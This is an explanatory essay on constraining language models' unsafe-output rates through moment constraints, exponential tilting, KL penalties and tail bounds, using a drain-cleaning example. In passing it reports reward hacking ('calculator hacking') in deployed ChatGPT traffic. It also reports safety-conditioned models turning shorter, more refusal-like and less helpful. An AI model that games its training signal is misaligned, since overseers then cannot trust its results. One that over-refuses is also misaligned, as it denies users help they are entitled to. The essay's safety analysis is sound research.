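# Can constraints on average behaviour limit how often a language model produces unsafe outputs?

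## Background: unsafe outputs as a matter of frequency

A moment constraint on a language model requires some measurable property to average a stated value, or at most that value, over everything the model might write. A developer might want half of a model's stories to mention a woman, or no more than one answer in a million to contain dangerous advice. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) showed how to train a model towards such requirements while otherwise changing it as little as possible. The paper focused mainly on topic control and social bias. Rare and dangerous outputs are a harder case, and it is not obvious that a constraint on averages can do much to limit them. To see why, we need to treat an unsafe output as an event with a probability.

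### A model as a distribution over outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For a given prompt, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 make an answer with probability 0.09. Because the model always produces some answer, the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, and each prompt has its own probability distribution over outputs. We write *a* for the *base model*, which is the model before any changes, and a(x) for the probability it gives to output x.

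Suppose the base model is a chat model and a user asks it how to clear a blocked drain. Most of the probability sits on answers that recommend a plunger or a drain snake. A little of it sits on answers that recommend pouring bleach on top of an acidic cleaner, which releases chlorine gas. Put every answer that counts as dangerous advice into one set, the *unsafe set* U. The *unsafe rate* is the probability that a single sampled answer falls in U:

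a(U) = Σ a(x), summed over all x in U.

How safe the model is on a prompt then depends on the probability of U, which is seldom exactly zero. Khalifa and colleagues assume in their formal treatment that the base model gives every output some positive probability, which is a fair description of ordinary sampling from the full distribution. Under that assumption, U has positive probability whenever it contains any output.

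Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) use the same definition in *PosteriorBench*, treating a behaviour as a set of transcripts and its frequency as the probability of that set. They drew 50 million answers from a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, for each of 20 real user prompts and counted seven behaviours that a text search can recognise, such as profanity or a stray Chinese character. Of the 140 combinations of prompt and behaviour, 108 occurred at least 500 times, with probabilities from about one in 100,000 to one in ten. None of these behaviours is dangerous in itself, but their frequencies show how widely probabilities can vary even when one model answers short, ordinary requests.

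Testing one answer per prompt can miss most of the prompts that sometimes produce unsafe outputs. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 openly harmful requests to five small open models. Under greedy decoding, which picks the likeliest token at every step and so gives one fixed answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

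A share of 74% is compatible with very low unsafe rates on most requests, because a request with an unsafe rate of one in 10,000 has a 63% chance of yielding at least one harmful answer in 10,000 draws. An automatic judge labelled the answers, and if it raised a false alarm once in 10,000 answers, a perfectly safe model would produce a similar figure. False alarms are unlikely to explain the whole Llama result, though, because Olmo-3-7B had a much lower share under the same judge.

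An unsafe rate can describe a single prompt or an average over a distribution of prompts, and a figure means little unless it is clear which one was measured. If the unsafe rate is 1% for one conversation in 10,000 and practically zero for the rest, the average is one in a million. The average would be the same if every conversation had a rate of exactly one in a million. The first situation is much more likely, since Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a request could change its unsafe rate by several orders of magnitude.

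The best evidence on rates in real traffic comes from a developer's own data. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. One of them, "calculator hacking", is a form of reward hacking, which is behaviour that games the training signal. It occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses, or about one in 2,800.

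### Detectors, features and moment constraints

Developers cannot specify the unsafe set U directly to a computer, so they use a *detector*, which is a classifier or a second language model acting as judge. Detectors err in both directions. One may flag an answer that warns the user never to mix bleach with acid, yet miss advice to mix them if the wording is unusual. The set of outputs that a detector flags therefore overlaps with U but does not match it exactly. Williams and colleagues note that their reported rates come from fixed graders, which they validated but which may still be imperfect.

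A detector's verdict is a *feature*, a function φ that assigns a number to each output. Some features take several values. The judge that Angell and colleagues used gives each answer a harm score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They counted an answer as harmful if it scored 0.75 or more, which turns the score into an *indicator feature*, one that equals 1 if the output has a property and 0 if it does not. The average of an indicator feature is the probability that an output has the property. If the detector flags three answers in a thousand, its verdicts average 0.003, which is the frequency of flagged answers. The average of a graded harm score is not a probability, because it mixes how often harm occurs with how bad it is.

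A *moment constraint* fixes an average of this sort ("moment" is the statistician's word for it). For a new distribution p over outputs, it has the form

E φ(x) = μ, with x drawn from p,

where E stands for the average and μ is the value the developer has chosen. Khalifa and colleagues illustrate it with two indicator features. The first is 1 if a text is about sports, and they require an average of 1.0. An indicator feature can only average 1 if every single output has the property, so this constraint amounts to a rule for each text. They call it *pointwise*. The second feature is 1 if the text mentions a female character, and they require an average of 0.5. No individual text can satisfy or break that requirement, which concerns the collection as a whole, and they call it *distributional*.

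The drain example can illustrate both kinds. Requiring the dangerous-advice detector to average 0 forbids every flagged answer, while requiring it to average one in a million allows a few. For safety, the natural form is a ceiling, "at most μ", since no developer would object to a rate below the limit. A developer can also combine constraints, such as a ceiling on flagged answers and a requirement that 30% of answers suggest calling a plumber.

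### Distance from the base model

A great many distributions satisfy any such list. One of them returns the same polite refusal to every prompt, which brings the unsafe rate to zero and makes the model useless. What rules it out is a second demand, that p stay close to the base model. The usual measure of closeness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

KL(p, a) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / a(x) ), summed over all outputs x.

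We divide each output's new probability by its old one, take the logarithm, and average the logarithms under the new distribution. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Two outcomes are enough to see it work. Sort all answers to the drain question into unsafe and safe. Let the base model have an unsafe rate of 1%, and let the new distribution have a rate of 0.1%. With natural logarithms:

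| Outcome | Base probability | New probability | New probability × log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.01 | 0.001 | −0.0023 |
| Safe | 0.99 | 0.999 | +0.0090 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.0067 |

The divergence is 0.0067 nats, where a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. For comparison, suppose the base model opens half its answers with a greeting and the new distribution opens 90% of them that way. This harmless change in style has a divergence of 0.37 nats. The fixed refusal has a much larger divergence. When a distribution puts all its probability on one output, its divergence is the logarithm of one over that output's probability under the base model. If the base model would produce that exact refusal once in a billion draws, the divergence is 20.7 nats.

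The order of the two distributions affects the KL divergence. In the drain example KL(a, p), with the base model first, is 0.0141, about double KL(p, a). If the new unsafe rate falls to zero, KL(p, a) is only 0.0101, but KL(a, p) is infinite because the base model still produces outputs that the new distribution has made impossible. Xun and colleagues had this problem when scoring samplers, so they capped each response's contribution to prevent a single missing output from determining the score. The names "forward" and "reverse" KL don't reliably show the order, so it is safer to check which distribution comes first. Khalifa and colleagues, for example, use "forward" for the divergence of their ideal distribution from the base model and "reverse" for the divergence of their trained network from the base model.

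One reason to stay close to the base model is to preserve fluency. Khalifa and colleagues start from an old problem, which is that training a text generator to maximise a reward raises the average reward but makes the text less coherent and fluent. Researchers often attribute this to the model moving too far from the base model. Open-ended writing usually has no reference answer, so the base model is the only available measure of fluency. Closeness also protects diversity, because a distribution that concentrates its probability on a few texts, as the fixed refusal does, will normally be far from the base model. Closeness preserves knowledge too. The chat model's knowledge about drains takes the form of higher probabilities for correct answers than for incorrect ones, so a new distribution that keeps those proportions keeps the knowledge. It also keeps the base model's mistakes wherever no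 constraint affects them.

*Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) reports experiments in which conditioning a teacher model on written safety principles made its outputs shorter, less diverse and more like refusals. A student model trained to imitate that teacher then gave shorter answers with less explanation and became less helpful. A KL penalty, which penalises divergence from a reference model, preserves that model's qualities. In this training the reference model was the teacher, whose range of outputs had already narrowed.

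### Small rates at large scale

An unsafe rate of one in a million looks negligible. At a billion responses a day it means

1,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1,000 unsafe responses a day.

This is arithmetic, not a measurement of any product, but a billion a day is a realistic volume. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, when the service had just over 700 million weekly users. At the same rate per user, 1.2 billion users would send a little over 4 billion messages a day, and an unsafe response rate of one in a million would mean more than 4,000 unsafe responses a day. This estimate is rough because the number of messages per user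 may have changed. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, which would raise the total, while a large intake of new users would lower the average.

Angell and colleagues make a similar calculation for a smaller service. With a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of an unsafe response, they expect one harmful output a day. They mistakenly equate this with the chance of seeing at least one, which is about 63%. The two numbers are close only when both are small. At a billion queries a day and the same rate, the distinction no longer matters, because a day without an unsafe response is practically impossible. At that volume, a developer would need an unsafe rate of one in a billion to expect no more than one unsafe response a day, and roughly one in 365 billion to expect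 no more than one a year.

The multiplication is valid only if the rate is an average over the traffic the service actually receives. Angell and colleagues estimated their rates for openly harmful requests, but most people ask about ordinary things such as plumbing, so those rates cannot simply be multiplied by a billion. The product also does not measure how bad each unsafe response is, or whether the user acts on it.

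Ordinary testing also misses unsafe outputs this rare. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a model that looks safe in a small beta test but reveals dangerous information over billions of requests. A test of 10,000 responses has only about a 1% chance of showing a behaviour that occurs once in a million responses. This is an example of the poor statistical resolution that *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) identifies in direct evaluation. A mathematical guarantee is appealing largely because, if a constraint could force the unsafe rate below a known figure, a developer could know that limit without having to observe failures.

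### The target and the trained model

Whether moment constraints can supply such a guarantee is two questions, because the method involves two distributions. The first, the *target distribution*, is the one that meets the constraints with the least KL divergence from the base model. A formula defines it by scoring finished outputs, but gives no direct way to generate an answer token by token. Khalifa and colleagues therefore train a network, the second distribution, to approximate the target. They treat finding the target and fitting the network as separate problems, and measure how far the fitted network remains from its target. *ThinkSafe* (2026), a safety training method for reasoning models, makes the same division. Its optimality result applies to the target, and it analyses the additional effect of imperfect fine-tuning separately.

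The first question is whether the target distribution has a low unsafe rate. That depends on which features the developer constrains, how well the detector matches the unsafe set, and what an average implies about rare events. The second question is whether the *trained model*, the network that the developer deploys and users interact with, has a similarly low rate. Its rate may be higher because it only approximates the target. For example, the target might give dangerous drain advice a probability of one in a million while the network gives it one in 10,000. At a billion responses a day, the network would then produce 100,000 unsafe answers instead of 1,000.

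## The closest distribution that meets the constraints

The target distribution is the p that minimises KL(p, a) while keeping the average of each constrained feature φᵢ at its required value μᵢ and the total probability at one. Although p has a separate value for every possible text, the solution has only one unknown number for each feature.

### Deriving the exponential tilt

The method of Lagrange multipliers turns a problem with constraints into one without them. We attach an unknown number, a multiplier, to each constraint and subtract the constraint terms from the quantity we want to minimise. With λᵢ for the features and ν for the total probability, this gives

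L = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / a(x) ) − Σᵢ λᵢ ( Σ p(x) φᵢ(x) − μᵢ ) − ν ( Σ p(x) − 1 ).

At the minimum, a tiny change in the probability of any single output leaves L unchanged. We therefore differentiate L with respect to p(x) and set the result to zero:

log( p(x) / a(x) ) + 1 − λ·φ(x) − ν = 0,

where λ·φ(x) is shorthand for λ₁φ₁(x) + λ₂φ₂(x) and so on. Taking exponentials gives

p(x) = a(x) exp( λ·φ(x) ) exp( ν − 1 ).

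The last factor is the same for every output, so its only job is to make the probabilities add up to one. We write it as 1/Z and get

p(x) = a(x) exp( λ·φ(x) ) / Z, with Z = Σ a(x) exp( λ·φ(x) ).

This is the *exponential tilt* of the base model. It multiplies each output's old probability by a factor that depends on the output's features, then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. A positive λ favours outputs with a high value of the feature, and a negative λ penalises them. For example, if the feature is a harm score that rises in steps of 0.25 and λ is −4, each extra step multiplies an output's weight by exp(−1), or about 0.37.

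The formula leaves λ open, and the constraints determine it. With a single feature, raising λ always raises the feature's average (the rate of increase is the variance of the feature under p), so only one value of λ can give the required average. With several features we have to solve for all the multipliers together, because a change in one usually shifts the other averages. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, find them by maximising

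λ·μ − log Z,

a concave function of λ whose greatest value equals the KL divergence of the target from the base model. In practice a developer must estimate λ from samples, which becomes hard when unsafe outputs are rare.

Some lists of constraints have no solution. For example, no distribution can have 80% of answers recommend only a plunger and 40% recommend only a drain snake. Other lists contain redundant features, such as "flagged" and "not flagged". Many combinations of multipliers then give the same p, so λ is not unique even though the target is.

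### From 1% to 0.01%

We return to the drain question and assume for now that the detector flags exactly the unsafe answers. The feature φ is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. The base model's unsafe rate is 1%, and the developer wants to reduce it to 0.01%.

Odds make the calculation easy. The odds of an unsafe answer are its probability divided by the probability of a safe one. Tilting multiplies the weight of every unsafe answer by exp(λ) and leaves the weight of every safe answer alone, so it multiplies the odds by exp(λ). The odds have to fall from 1 to 99 to 1 to 9,999, which is a reduction by a factor of 101. Hence

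λ = log( 1/101 ) ≈ −4.62.

For an indicator feature with base rate q and target rate μ, Smith and colleagues give the general formula λ = log( μ(1 − q) / ((1 − μ)q) ).

The normalising constant adds up the weights after tilting. The unsafe answers contribute 0.01/101 and the safe ones 0.99, so

Z = 0.000099 + 0.99 ≈ 0.9901.

Dividing by Z scales every safe answer up by 1%. Each unsafe answer ends up with one hundredth of its old probability. The KL divergence is

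0.0001 × log( 0.0001 / 0.01 ) + 0.9999 × log( 0.9999 / 0.99 ) ≈ 0.0095 nats,

which is about a fortieth of the cost of making greetings more common in the earlier example. A hundredfold reduction in the unsafe rate is cheap here because 99% of the base model's probability was already on safe answers and hardly has to move.

The next table shows the tilt applied to an imaginary base model with four possible answers. The last column shows a different distribution that also has an unsafe rate of 0.01%.

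| Answer | Base model | Target | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a plunger | 0.66 | 0.6666 | 0.3333 |
| Use a drain snake | 0.33 | 0.3333 | 0.6666 |
| Pour bleach on an acidic cleaner | 0.008 | 0.00008 | 0.00008 |
| Mix bleach with an ammonia cleaner | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

In the target, the plunger is still twice as likely as the drain snake, and the acidic mixture is still four times as likely as the ammonia one. This holds in general. If two outputs have the same feature values, both get the same factor exp(λ·φ)/Z, which cancels when we divide one probability by the other:

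p(x) / p(x′) = a(x) / a(x′).

So the constraint changes how often unsafe answers occur, but not the proportion of each kind among them. If one in five of the base model's unsafe answers could kill someone, so could one in five of the target distribution's. The feature has the same value for a lethal answer as for a slightly careless one, so the tilt scales the probability of both by the same factor.

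If the detector misses a dangerous answer, that answer gets a feature value of 0. The tilt then raises its probability by 1%, as it does for the good advice.

### Why no other distribution is closer

The derivation found a point where small changes to p make almost no difference to the KL divergence, but it didn't show that this point is the minimum. KL divergence is strictly convex in p, meaning it curves upwards in every direction, so the point is the only minimum among the distributions that meet the constraints. A second argument also shows how much larger the divergence is for every alternative.

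Let c be any distribution that meets the constraints. Then

KL(c, a) = KL(c, p) + KL(p, a).

This is the *Pythagorean identity*. The proof subtracts KL(c, p) from KL(c, a). The terms in log c(x) cancel, leaving the average under c of log( p(x) / a(x) ). By the tilt formula, this logarithm is λ·φ(x) − log Z. Its average depends on c only through the feature averages, which equal μ for every distribution that meets the constraints, so the difference is λ·μ − log Z for every such c. When c = p, KL(c, p) is zero, so the difference equals KL(p, a).

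KL(c, p) is zero if c equals p and positive otherwise, so every other compliant distribution is farther from the base model than p is. The rival in the table, for example, has the right unsafe rate but also swaps the probabilities of the plunger and the drain snake, which the constraint doesn't require. Its divergence from the base model is 0.2405 nats, of which 0.0095 comes from meeting the constraint and 0.2310 from the swap.

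The name comes from geometry. Csiszár and Shields (2004), in *Information Theory and Statistics*, treat KL divergence as an analogue of squared distance. If the compliant distributions are a flat sheet and the base model is a point above it, the target is the foot of the perpendicular from that point to the sheet. Any other point on the sheet forms a right triangle with the target and the base model, with the line from the base model to that other point as the hypotenuse.

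The identity is useful to a developer who adds a constraint later. Suppose p already meets the old constraints, and the developer now wants the distribution closest to the base model a that meets both the old constraints and a new one. Every candidate c meets the old constraints, so KL(c, a) and KL(c, p) differ by the fixed amount KL(p, a), and the same candidate minimises both. Khalifa and colleagues use this property to argue that the developer can start from p instead of the base model. The developer must still enforce the old constraints, because tilting p to meet only the new one would change the averages that the old ones fixed.

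### Origins of the method

The formula is much older than neural language models. In 1957 the physicist E. T. Jaynes proposed the principle of maximum entropy, arguing that if we know only a few averages about a system, we should choose the most spread-out distribution that agrees with them. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and it is highest for the uniform distribution, which gives every outcome the same probability. Khalifa and colleagues note that Jaynes's principle is the special case of their problem in which the base distribution is uniform, since minimising the divergence from a uniform distribution is the same as maximising entropy.

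A language model's distribution over sequences of tokens is far from uniform, since a uniform one would produce gibberish, so text requires the version of the theorem that allows an arbitrary base. Smith and colleagues credit this general theorem to Solomon Kullback, whose 1959 book appeared two years after Jaynes's work. Imre Csiszár developed the geometry in the 1970s for both finite and infinite sets of outcomes. Khalifa and colleagues apply a theorem that restates results from a later tutorial by Csiszár and Shields. The tutorial assumes a finite set of outcomes, which suits text with a maximum length.

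Language researchers had used the idea before 2020. Rosenfeld, Chen and Zhu described exponential models of whole sentences in 2001. Khalifa and colleagues, who acknowledge that they found this work only while finishing their own paper, added a large pretrained network as the base and a single framework for pointwise and distributional requirements.

### Requirements on every output and on proportions

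A tilt with a finite λ cannot rule out any output that the base model can produce, because the factor exp(λ·φ) is always positive. This is fine for a target of 0.01% or 50%, but the formula can only approach a target of exactly 0 or exactly 1 as λ grows without limit.

The closest distribution still exists in those cases, and it is simpler than a tilt. Suppose every output must have some property. Any compliant distribution has to give zero probability to outputs without the property. All the remaining outputs have φ = 1, so the exponential factor is the same for each of them and disappears when we normalise. What remains is the base model conditioned on the property:

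p(x) = a(x) / a(B) if x is in B, and 0 otherwise,

where B is the set of outputs with the property and a(B) is the probability that the base model produces one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Outputs with curses get probability zero, and all others keep their probabilities relative to one another. A developer can sample from such a distribution by rejection, which means drawing from the base model and discarding what breaks the rule.

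The same construction works for correctness. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) define a target for mathematical reasoning by removing the base model's incorrect answers and keeping the relative proportions of the correct ones. They wanted to avoid the loss of diversity that often follows reinforcement learning, when a model comes to rely on a few ways of solving a problem. Their target adds no preference among correct answers beyond the base model's own.

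The divergence of a conditioned distribution from the base model is −log a(B), where a(B) is the probability the base model gives to the texts the condition allows. The divergence is therefore small when the condition excludes only rare texts, and larger when the texts it allows are themselves rare. Forbidding unsafe answers to the drain question leaves 99% of the probability, so the divergence is 0.0101 nats. Khalifa and colleagues report that the word "amazing" appears in about one in a thousand of GPT-2's texts, so requiring it in every text gives a divergence of 6.9 nats.

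For the drain question, a complete ban takes the model only 0.0006 nats further from the base model in KL divergence than a rate of 0.01% does, so staying close to the base model gives a developer almost no reason to allow the last few unsafe answers. The greater risk with either requirement is losing good answers that the detector flags by mistake. If the detector flags warnings against mixing cleaners, the 0.01% target removes at least 99% of those warnings and the ban removes all of them. Losing them adds little to the KL divergence because the base model rarely gave them.

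When a constraint sets a proportion, the closest distribution still includes outputs both with and without the feature. One model that Khalifa and colleagues studied wrote biographies, only 7.4% of which were about women. For a target of 50%, λ is about 2.53. The tilt makes each biography of a woman 6.8 times as likely and reduces the probability of every other biography to 54% of its old value.

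The two kinds of requirement can be combined, for example when every biography must be about an athlete and half must be about women. The target is then the base model restricted to athletes and tilted within that group so that half the biographies are about women. When any requirement concerns proportions, Khalifa and colleagues prefer to use the tilt formula for all of them, with very large multipliers in place of infinite ones. This approximates the target as closely as one likes, but if one of the requirements is a safety rule, forbidden outputs become extremely unlikely but still possible.

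### Ceilings

So far the constraints have fixed averages exactly, which can be absurd for a safety requirement. If the base model's unsafe rate is already 0.001%, requiring exactly 0.01% gives a λ of about +2.30 and a target that produces unsafe answers ten times as often as the base model. A ceiling of "at most 0.01%" avoids this. The base model already meets the ceiling and has zero distance from itself, so p = a, λ = 0 and Z = 1.

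If the base model's rate exceeds the ceiling, the closest compliant distribution has a rate exactly at the ceiling. Suppose instead that the closest compliant distribution, p, had a rate below the ceiling. Blending a small enough amount of the base model into p would give a distribution that still complied and, because KL divergence is convex, was closer to the base model than p. So p could not have been the closest. A developer who sets a ceiling of 0.01% should therefore expect a rate of 0.01%, not a lower one. The solution is the same as in the worked example, with λ negative.

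With several constraints, each ceiling has its own multiplier, which is zero unless the ceiling limits the solution. Checking the base model against each ceiling separately can miss a ceiling that limits the solution only because of another constraint. For example, a base model might stay just below its ceiling for dangerous advice, but the developer might also require more answers to give detailed instructions for chemical drain cleaners. On its own, the second requirement would push the rate of dangerous advice above the ceiling, so the ceiling now limits the solution and its multiplier becomes negative.

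### Averages over many prompts

The calculations above are for one prompt. A deployed model answers many, and a developer can constrain a feature's average for each prompt separately or only its average over all prompts. *disco*, a software library for distributional control (Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman, 2023), constrains the average over all prompts. Each prompt has its own base distribution and its own Z, but all prompts share the same λ, which the library adjusts until the feature's average over prompts and outputs reaches the required value.

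A shared λ can leave large differences between prompts. Suppose that 2% of prompts have an unsafe rate of 50% and the others have a rate of zero. The average is 1%, as in the drain example. Reducing it to 0.01% requires a rate of 0.5% on the dangerous prompts, so a user who sends one of them faces fifty times the average rate. The required λ is now −5.29. It differs from the value in the drain example, despite the same base average and target, because λ depends on how the unsafe outputs are spread over the prompts.

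Smith and colleagues constrain each prompt separately in an experiment on children's stories. They score a story −1 if the character with a given profession is male, 0 if the character's gender is ambiguous and 1 if the character is female. They require an average of 0 for each profession, so each profession gets its own multiplier. Separate constraints prevent a surplus of female nurses from offsetting a shortage of female lawyers, but they work only for prompts that the developer has thought of. Smith and colleagues note that foreseeing every prompt can be impractical.

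### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Developers more often limit the distance from the base model in a different way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of texts and assigns each output a score r(x). Training then aims to maximise

E r(x) − β KL(p, a), with x drawn from p.

The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the base model. Korbak and colleagues point out that without this penalty, the best distribution puts all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward. If the reward only separates safe from unsafe answers, all safe answers receive the same reward, so always giving the fixed polite refusal is as good a solution as any other distribution over safe answers.

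With the penalty, the optimum is

p(x) = a(x) exp( r(x) / β ) / Z.

The derivation is nearly the same as before. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) uses a single Lagrange multiplier, to make the probabilities add up to one, because there are no feature averages to fix. Korbak and colleagues show that maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence of the trained network from this tilted distribution. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) uses this equivalence to search for the closest approximation to the tilted distribution that small adjustments inside the network can achieve.

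The two formulas match if r(x)/β equals λ·φ(x). If unsafe answers get a reward of −1 and safe answers get 0, then λ is −1/β, and a β of about 0.217 reproduces the drain example. A developer using a constraint chooses the average and solves for λ, while one using a penalty chooses the reward and β first and gets whatever average results. The following table shows what happens when the weight from the drain example stays fixed while the base rate changes.

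| Base unsafe rate | Rate with λ fixed at −4.62 | λ needed for 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00099% | −2.30 |
| 1% | 0.01% | −4.62 |
| 10% | 0.11% | −7.01 |
| 50% | 0.98% | −9.21 |

On a prompt with a base rate of 50%, the fixed weight still removes most unsafe answers but leaves a rate almost a hundred times the intended limit. The developer could measure the result and try a smaller β, but this would be solving for λ by trial and error. No positive β is small enough to enforce a rule about every output. Khalifa and colleagues point out that the optimum of the penalised objective always keeps some probability on outputs that break the rule.

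A developer can also solve for β so that the divergence from the base model equals a chosen budget, an approach that *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) analyses. This fixes the divergence but not the average. For the drain question, a budget of 0.005 nats would reduce the unsafe rate from 1% to about 0.19%. The same budget would reduce the rate by a much smaller proportion on a prompt where half the answers are unsafe.

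Reward training can still aim at a required average if the developer solves for the multipliers λ first. One of the two methods that Smith and colleagues propose estimates λ from samples of the base model, then uses λ·φ(x) as the reward, with β equal to 1. The optimum of this training is the target distribution, apart from any error in the estimate of λ.

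## What a fixed average does and does not say about rare outputs

The target distribution meets its constraints exactly, but how much that limits the unsafe rate depends on the feature being averaged. In the best case, the feature is an error-free indicator of the unsafe set U, so its average is the unsafe rate. Capping the average at one in a million then caps the unsafe rate at the same value, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. At that rate, the chance of more than 1,200 unsafe answers in a billion independent draws is below one in 100 million. Real features fall short of this in several ways, some much more important than others.

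### Harm scores

A developer may have a graded score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Khalifa and colleagues allow features with any real value, such as the score that a soft classifier returns. Let s(x) be a harm score between 0 and 1, with average m. An output that scores t or more contributes at least t to the average, and no output contributes less than zero. So m is at least t times the probability of such an output, which gives *Markov's inequality*:

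P(s ≥ t) ≤ m / t.

If a model's average score is 0.001, at most 0.001/0.5 = 0.2% of its outputs can score 0.5 or above. At a billion outputs a day, that is up to two million. Without more information, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2%, because a model that scores 0.001 on every output has the same average as one that scores 0.5 on 0.2% of its outputs and 0 on the rest.

To guarantee through Markov's inequality that at most one output in a million scores 0.5 or more, the average score would have to be at most 0.0000005. Many classifiers never return a score that low, even for harmless answers. If harmless answers all score at least 0.0001, the average cannot fall below 0.0001, and applying the inequality to the raw score cannot give a bound below 0.02%. The easy remedy is to constrain the average of an indicator that equals 1 when the score is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

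Markov's inequality also requires scores that are never negative. Safety training often breaks this condition by using a cost model that gives unsafe answers a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost, and requiring the average to be at most zero. If a model answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and another at a cost of 5, the average is −2.5 and the constraint holds, although half the answers are unsafe. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem and calls it *safety compensation*.

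They compared two existing methods of this kind, SafeRLHF and SACPO, with their own, RePO. RePO replaces each negative cost with zero before averaging, so a very safe answer can no longer offset an unsafe one.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Answers with a cost above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 19.3% |
| Alpaca-7B | SafeRLHF | −12.50 | 9.4% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 3.9% |
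| Llama3.2-3B | SafeRLHF | −6.92 | 23.3% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 8.5% |

Every model in the table meets the constraint by a wide margin, yet one gives an unsafe answer almost a quarter of the time. Clipping the costs reduces unsafe answers considerably. In principle it could eliminate them, because the average clipped cost can be zero only if no answer is unsafe. But the trained models did not reach zero, and an unsafe rate of 3.9% is far from rare.

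### Using more than the mean

A developer who knows how much the scores vary can sometimes get a better bound. The variance σ² is the average squared distance of a score from the mean. It needs no new machinery, since the squared score is a feature like any other and can have its own moment constraint. The one-sided Chebyshev bound, or Cantelli's inequality, is

P(s ≥ m + k) ≤ σ² / (σ² + k²).

If the average is still 0.001 and σ is 0.01, a score of 0.5 is k = 0.499 above the mean. The bound then allows at most 0.04% of answers to score 0.5 or higher, a fifth of what Markov's inequality allows. A two-point distribution also attains this bound, with 0.04% of answers at 0.5 and the rest at about 0.0008. Markov's inequality gives the tighter bound if σ is above roughly 0.022.

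The *Chernoff bound* applies Markov's inequality to exp(θs) instead of s, where θ is any positive number:

P(s ≥ t) ≤ E exp(θs) / exp(θt).

The exponential grows so fast that a low average means high scores must be rare. Suppose θ is 20 and exp(20s) averages 1.1. Then at most 1.1/22,026 of outputs, or about 0.005%, can score 0.5 or higher. A distribution can approach this bound but not reach it, by placing about 0.005% of its outputs at 0.5 and giving the rest ever more negative scores, where the exponential is close to zero. Our harm score is never negative, so the exponential is always at least 1, and we can subtract 1 from the top and bottom of the fraction. That tightens the bound to about 0.00045%, which a model attains if its outputs score only 0 or 0.5.

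To use this much tighter bound, the developer has to establish that the average of exp(20s) is 1.1. An answer with a score of 1 contributes exp(20), or about 485 million, to that average. If such an answer occurs once in 10 million draws, it adds almost 50 to the average. A test of a million answers would miss it nine times out of ten, and the estimated average would then give no sign of the problem. The tighter bound therefore depends on knowing about rare outputs that the developer cannot easily observe.

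More elaborate averages do not always give tighter bounds. Pinelis (2013), in *An optimal three-way stable and monotonic spectrum of bounds on quantiles*, studies a family of bounds that runs from the exact tail probability to the exponential bound, which is the loosest. In one of his examples, shifted so that the lowest score is 0, the score is 0 with probability 75% and 4 with probability 25%. The chance of a score of 2 or more is therefore 25%. Markov's inequality gives an upper bound of 50%, Cantelli's gives 75%, and the Chernoff bound is 87% even with the best θ. At a threshold of 4, all three give exactly 25%. Since each bound is valid, a developer can compute all of them and use the smallest.

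Pinelis's better bounds use the average amount by which scores exceed a cut-off, which is chosen to suit the threshold. Constraints on severity use the same average.

### What the tilt adds

These inequalities hold for any distribution with the stated averages, even one with only two possible scores. The target distribution is less arbitrary because it is an exponential tilt of the base model. A ceiling on the mean harm score makes the tilt parameter λ negative, so the answers with the highest harm scores lose the largest share of their probability.

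For a base model with four possible scores and an average score of 0.008, capping the average at 0.001 requires a λ of about −7.95.

| Harm score | Base model | Target | Reduced by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 99.06% | (slight increase) |
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.92% | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.015% | 52 |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.00007% | 2,800 |

Only 0.015% of the target's answers score 0.5 or above, about a thirteenth of the 0.2% that Markov's inequality allows. We can also bound this figure in advance. Every answer with a score of at least t has its probability multiplied by at most exp(λt)/Z, so

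p(s ≥ t) ≤ a(s ≥ t) exp(λt) / Z.

In the example, this bound is 0.019%, close to the true value. Computing it requires the base model's rate of high scores, a(s ≥ t), which may be measurable even when the target's rate is too small to measure.

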